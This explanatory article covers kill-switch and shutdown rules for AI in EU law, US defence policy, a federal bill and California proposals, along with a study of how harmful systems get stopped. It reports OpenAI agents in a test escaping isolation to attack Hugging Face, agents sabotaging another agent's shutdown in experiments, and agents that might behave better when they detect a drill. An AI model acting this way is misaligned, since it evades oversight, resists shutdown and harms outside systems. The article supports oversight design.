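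These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU formally recognises the final version, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

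### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system or for the overseer's response. It requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a very slow stop on a dangerous machine would be hard to defend. A single time limit could hardly suit all the systems the law covers, which include both recruitment software and lifts.

The article also says nothing about practice. The deployer must choose trained people, but they don't have to rehearse the stop.

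The EU AI Act does not require the stop to work independently of the software it stops. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust but makes neither compulsory. By contrast, a factory machine's emergency stop must override every other function in every mode.

The provider must test that the system meets the Act's requirements, which should include the stop. But the Act sets no acceptable failure rate, and it doesn't require deployers to retest the stop after connecting the system to their own equipment.

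Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The objection is weakest on who may order a suspension, because Article 79 allows national regulators to make companies correct, withdraw or recall a system.

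### Deactivating part of a weapon

The AI Act exempts military systems. The US Defense Department's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

An operator might need to deactivate only one function. On a ship's defensive gun, for example, the crew might want to turn off automatic firing but keep the radar tracking incoming missiles. A partial shutdown preserves protection that a complete shutdown would remove, but it also creates more chances for a mode error, in which the crew is mistaken about which functions are on. The display that shows the status of each function is therefore as important as the switch.

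The directive also covers what a weapon must do when its operator does not respond. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or ask for more instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link must not choose new targets. The directive has stricter requirements for realistic testing than Article 14, but it does not set a response time either. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

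### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, during an internal security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed this. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July, but the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

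According to that draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to:

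- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department could also order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data so investigators could find out what went wrong.

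Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so complying would be much cheaper.

The bill's penalties are stronger than its requirements for checking that a shutdown works. The department would have to verify that a company had carried out an order, but the bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown beforehand. It also sets no conditions for restarting.

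It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But it does not define the other kinds. Congress could fix this by covering any test that affects an outside system.

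By September, according to The Indian Express (2026), the bill had stalled. A separate Senate bill announced that month also proposes an emergency button.

### California's order and what followed

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that reopened the question. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days after he signed the order, his office named four advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

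California published the recommendations in November. They include emergency shutdown authority, mandatory independent oversight and a power to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) explains that developers would be responsible for containing their own systems, and the state would step in if they refused.

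UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to issue an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

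The recommendations would also address the weakness in the federal bill by requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper report, says developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and have independent experts test these procedures periodically. The tests would check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

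None of this is law yet, and state legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

| Instrument | Status in November 2026 | Who decides to stop | Check that the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Law, applies from December 2027 | The deployer's overseer | General compliance testing |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Trained operators | Realistic testing of the weapon |
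| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | Verification after an order |
| California's proposals | Recommendations | The developer, then the state | Periodic independent tests |

Government orders are suited to harm that develops over hours or days. California's proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophes. Even a 24-hour deadline does not help when an agent can delete a company's database in nine seconds.

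### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops a harmful system. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

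In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Financial Express, summarising an earlier version of the paper, reports that these incidents had "no usable stop", but a usable stop can go unused. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and died ten days later. People passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. None of them pressed the clearly marked stop button beside them, which anyone could have used.

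Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, usually by withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could often have intervened but lacked clear legal authority. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agentic systems, people mostly lacked the technical means to intervene. A new legal power to shut systems down would therefore help more with the first group, while the second also needs engineering.

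The 80% figure is much better supported than this explanation. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five. Those 24 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

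Under Perez's definition, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not a stop. The case of a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child therefore counts as "no stop". But he lists Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal collision as a stop, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

The 80% figure, like the counts by Wang and colleagues, covers only reported incidents, so it does not measure how often attempts to stop a system fail.

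Perez also surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI governance. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when to restart. He proposes a duty to maintain a stop at every point where an agentic system can be halted, backups for when a stop fails, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure such systems run on.

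### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations hold *stand-down drills* before giving agents access to their systems. In a drill, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The check should also catch any script the agent has left running.

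The article also recommends that organisations test agents as a team, because the Hugging Face attack showed that agents acting together can do things that tests of single agents would miss. A study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, described in Financial Express, provides some experimental support for this. It put 17 AI models in settings where another agent was due to be shut down. Agents sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Telling them not to interfere reduced the sabotage but did not end it. These were controlled experiments, so the percentages do not predict how often agents would sabotage a shutdown in an ordinary workplace.

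A useful drill might start several agents on a realistic task, with one of them launching a long-running program. The person on duty would get no warning before having to stop them, unlike the airline pilots who knew which failure was coming. Observers would record when the last agent action occurred and try every key that should have stopped working.

A few successful drills prove little about rare failures. If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in *n* independent drills is

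(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A stop that fails one time in ten (*p* = 0.1) would still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. Thirty successes are therefore reasonable evidence that the stop fails less often than that, but an organisation would need about 300 to show with similar confidence that it fails less than one time in a hundred. An agent that behaves better when it detects a drill could pass all 300, which is another reason to enforce the stop outside the model.

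### Objections to a kill switch

Shutting down an AI system can harm people who depend on it. The Indian Express gives the example of power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that an abrupt stop could spread disruption. A stop can also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not fully restore access until 1 July.

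More limited stops are a good answer to many of these problems. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at a data analytics company, recommends being able to revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest of the business. Security specialists interviewed by IT Brew suggest giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire. Expiry limits what an agent can do even if nobody notices a problem, though it may interrupt legitimate work.

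The federal bill would have regulators consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same fault, and a human backup team needs to have stayed in practice.

A shutdown control can also be misused. A hacker who takes it over could disable a service that millions of people use. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make this harder, but would also slow an emergency stop.

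Governments may also use the power wrongly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Keeping the order in force during reconsideration, as the act would, makes sense if the danger is real, but a mistaken order could easily last a week. In June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify its order, and Anthropic disputed the need for it. That dispute is a reason for caution about emergency powers, but also for a statute that specifies what evidence the government needs and how a company can appeal.

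The British government made a different objection when it rejected a kill switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar, the government said that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a full shutdown as a last resort. Some experts have suggested building the stop into AI chips, but The Indian Express reports that the design changes could take years.

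The objection is convincing against a switch meant to turn off all AI, but less so against an order for one company to stop a system on its own servers. Stopping that system could end an attack in progress even if other people have copies of the model.

To use a kill switch, a company still has to know that its system is responsible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later, so until then nobody at OpenAI would have known to press a kill switch.
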